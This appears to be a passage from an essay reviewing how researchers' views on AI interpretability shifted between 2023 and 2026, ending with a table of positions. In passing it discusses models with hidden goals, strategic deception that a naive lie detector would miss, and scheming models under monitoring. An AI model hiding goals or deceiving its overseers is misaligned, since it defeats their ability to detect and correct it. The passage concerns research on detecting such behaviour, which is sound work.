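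In 2026, a critic of the pragmatic approach objected that it would gradually stop researchers from trying to understand anything. Pragmatic researchers compare methods that use a model's internals with simpler methods that take less work. If a project teaches them something about the model but its method does worse than the simpler ones, they will probably drop it. They will keep the projects that improved a score, whether or not those projects explained anything. The critic thought that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the chosen measure.

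The critic's example was natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular statement in their descriptions, so the descriptions don't explain a mechanism. They may also report thoughts the model never had, which makes them risky as monitors. But the critic went too far in suggesting that the autoencoders fail both as explanations and as monitors, because they had already led Anthropic to a fault in its training data.

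Google DeepMind had partly anticipated the objection. A practical test can measure understanding directly. For example, researchers can try to find a goal hidden in a model, or use an explanation to predict what a small change to the prompt will do. The team also knew that a bad test could mislead people. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

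This answers the objection for ideas that researchers can test soon. It works less well for ideas that take several years to produce useful predictions, which the two-week limit would probably discourage even though researchers may extend it. The team replied that curiosity-driven work was already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. If so, more practical work could be an improvement for now, and the critic's warning would matter more if most of the field followed the team's advice.

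*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both Nanda and Gao, took a position between theirs. It agreed with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argued that each side had missed something important.

### Did anyone change their mind about harm?

Like Nanda, Amodei still thought that interpretability was good on balance. He listed faster interpretability research among several ideas with "few meaningful downsides". In the same essay, he said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, and urged competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. He evidently didn't consider this competition a serious downside, though someone worried about a race between AI companies might.

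The most direct discussion of whether safety research does good or harm was in the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement. A commenter who was apparently Richard Ngo wrote that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an intelligent agent is, were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good" to him. He was unsure whether most other safety work, including tests of dangerous abilities and almost all governance work, helped, did harm or made no difference. He thought a contribution was reliably good only if the people making it were trying to do something principled.

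Ngo had defended interpretability in similar terms in 2023, with Galileo as his example. This time he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Nanda expected the pragmatic approach to make the field more useful, but it made Ngo less confident that the field's work would be good. He worried that it would draw people away from science and towards engineering, and that some of the work might end up mainly as evidence to persuade politicians.

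Another participant, apparently Rohin Shah, disagreed. He thought that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that engineering work on safety substantially reduces risk overall. He thought any reasonable part of the AI safety community, including people doing basic science, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he agreed that the basic scientists were less likely to do harm. On this view, interpretability is a good bet with some chance of backfiring, and so are the alternatives.

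A third commenter questioned whether curiosity was safe, since it had probably been the main force behind AI progress until recently, and hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow it without thinking strategically about the results. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had wanted to understand thought, but that the field had set this goal aside when it turned to scaling up deep learning and chasing measurable scores. Neither offered evidence that could settle the old question of whether understanding how intelligence works mostly helps people control it or build more of it.

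Nanda's view of whether interpretability research does more good than harm became more complicated in 2026, when he defended research into training models on their own internals while accepting that it could make them harder to interpret. He had long acknowledged that his work might speed up AI progress, but this newer worry concerns a use of interpretability meant to make models safer.

### What happened to the critics?

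Redwood's researchers had done much of their rethinking earlier. In 2022, they tried to measure how well people understood induction heads, and by the time of the 2023 dialogue they were arguing that such explanations fell far short. When Nanda revised his view in May 2025, a commenter who was apparently Shlegeris welcomed the change and said he had been dismayed for years by how much people in AI safety emphasized interpretability. He doubted that it would help much with safely using a model known to be scheming. His tone was, if anything, more negative than in 2023, when his side had called the field a reasonable bet, but the two statements are compatible, because someone can want a field to exist and still think it is much too large.

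Google DeepMind also moved towards Casper's position. In 2023, Casper complained that researchers rarely asked whether their methods beat simpler ones. By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team, one of the best known in the field, had made that comparison central to its work. Segerie stood by his main criticism in the later review of his post.

The table compares these positions. All the later ones except Nanda's date from 2025 or earlier, and the people who held them may have changed their minds since.

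| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 2023: try to understand a whole model, although the attempt may fail | 2025: complete understanding is unrealistic, but a medium-sized benefit is likely; 2026: trusts no lie detector yet | Size and sufficiency, not sign |
| Google DeepMind's team | 2024: improve SAEs and scale them to larger models | December 2025: work on concrete safety problems with whatever method does best | Size |
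| Anthropic | October 2023: the next main obstacle is engineering | April 2025, Amodei: detect most problems by 2027, and have a reliable scan in 5–10 years | No retreat; more specific claims about size |
| Gao, OpenAI | Not established | December 2025: complete understanding may be impossible but is worth pursuing | Not established |
| Ngo | August 2023: the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning | December 2025, apparently: one of two robustly good areas of AI safety | None |
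| Shah | August 2023: a bet on new things people could do with models | December 2025, apparently: any part of AI safety may do harm, basic science less probably than most | None clear |
| Greenblatt and Shlegeris, Redwood | December 2023: far from useful, but worth some resources | May 2025, apparently Shlegeris: the field has had far too much emphasis | None clear |
| Casper | 2023: researchers should compare their methods with simpler ones | Not established | Not established |
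| Segerie | August 2023: too popular, with better alternatives | Later review: other safety work has done more good | None |
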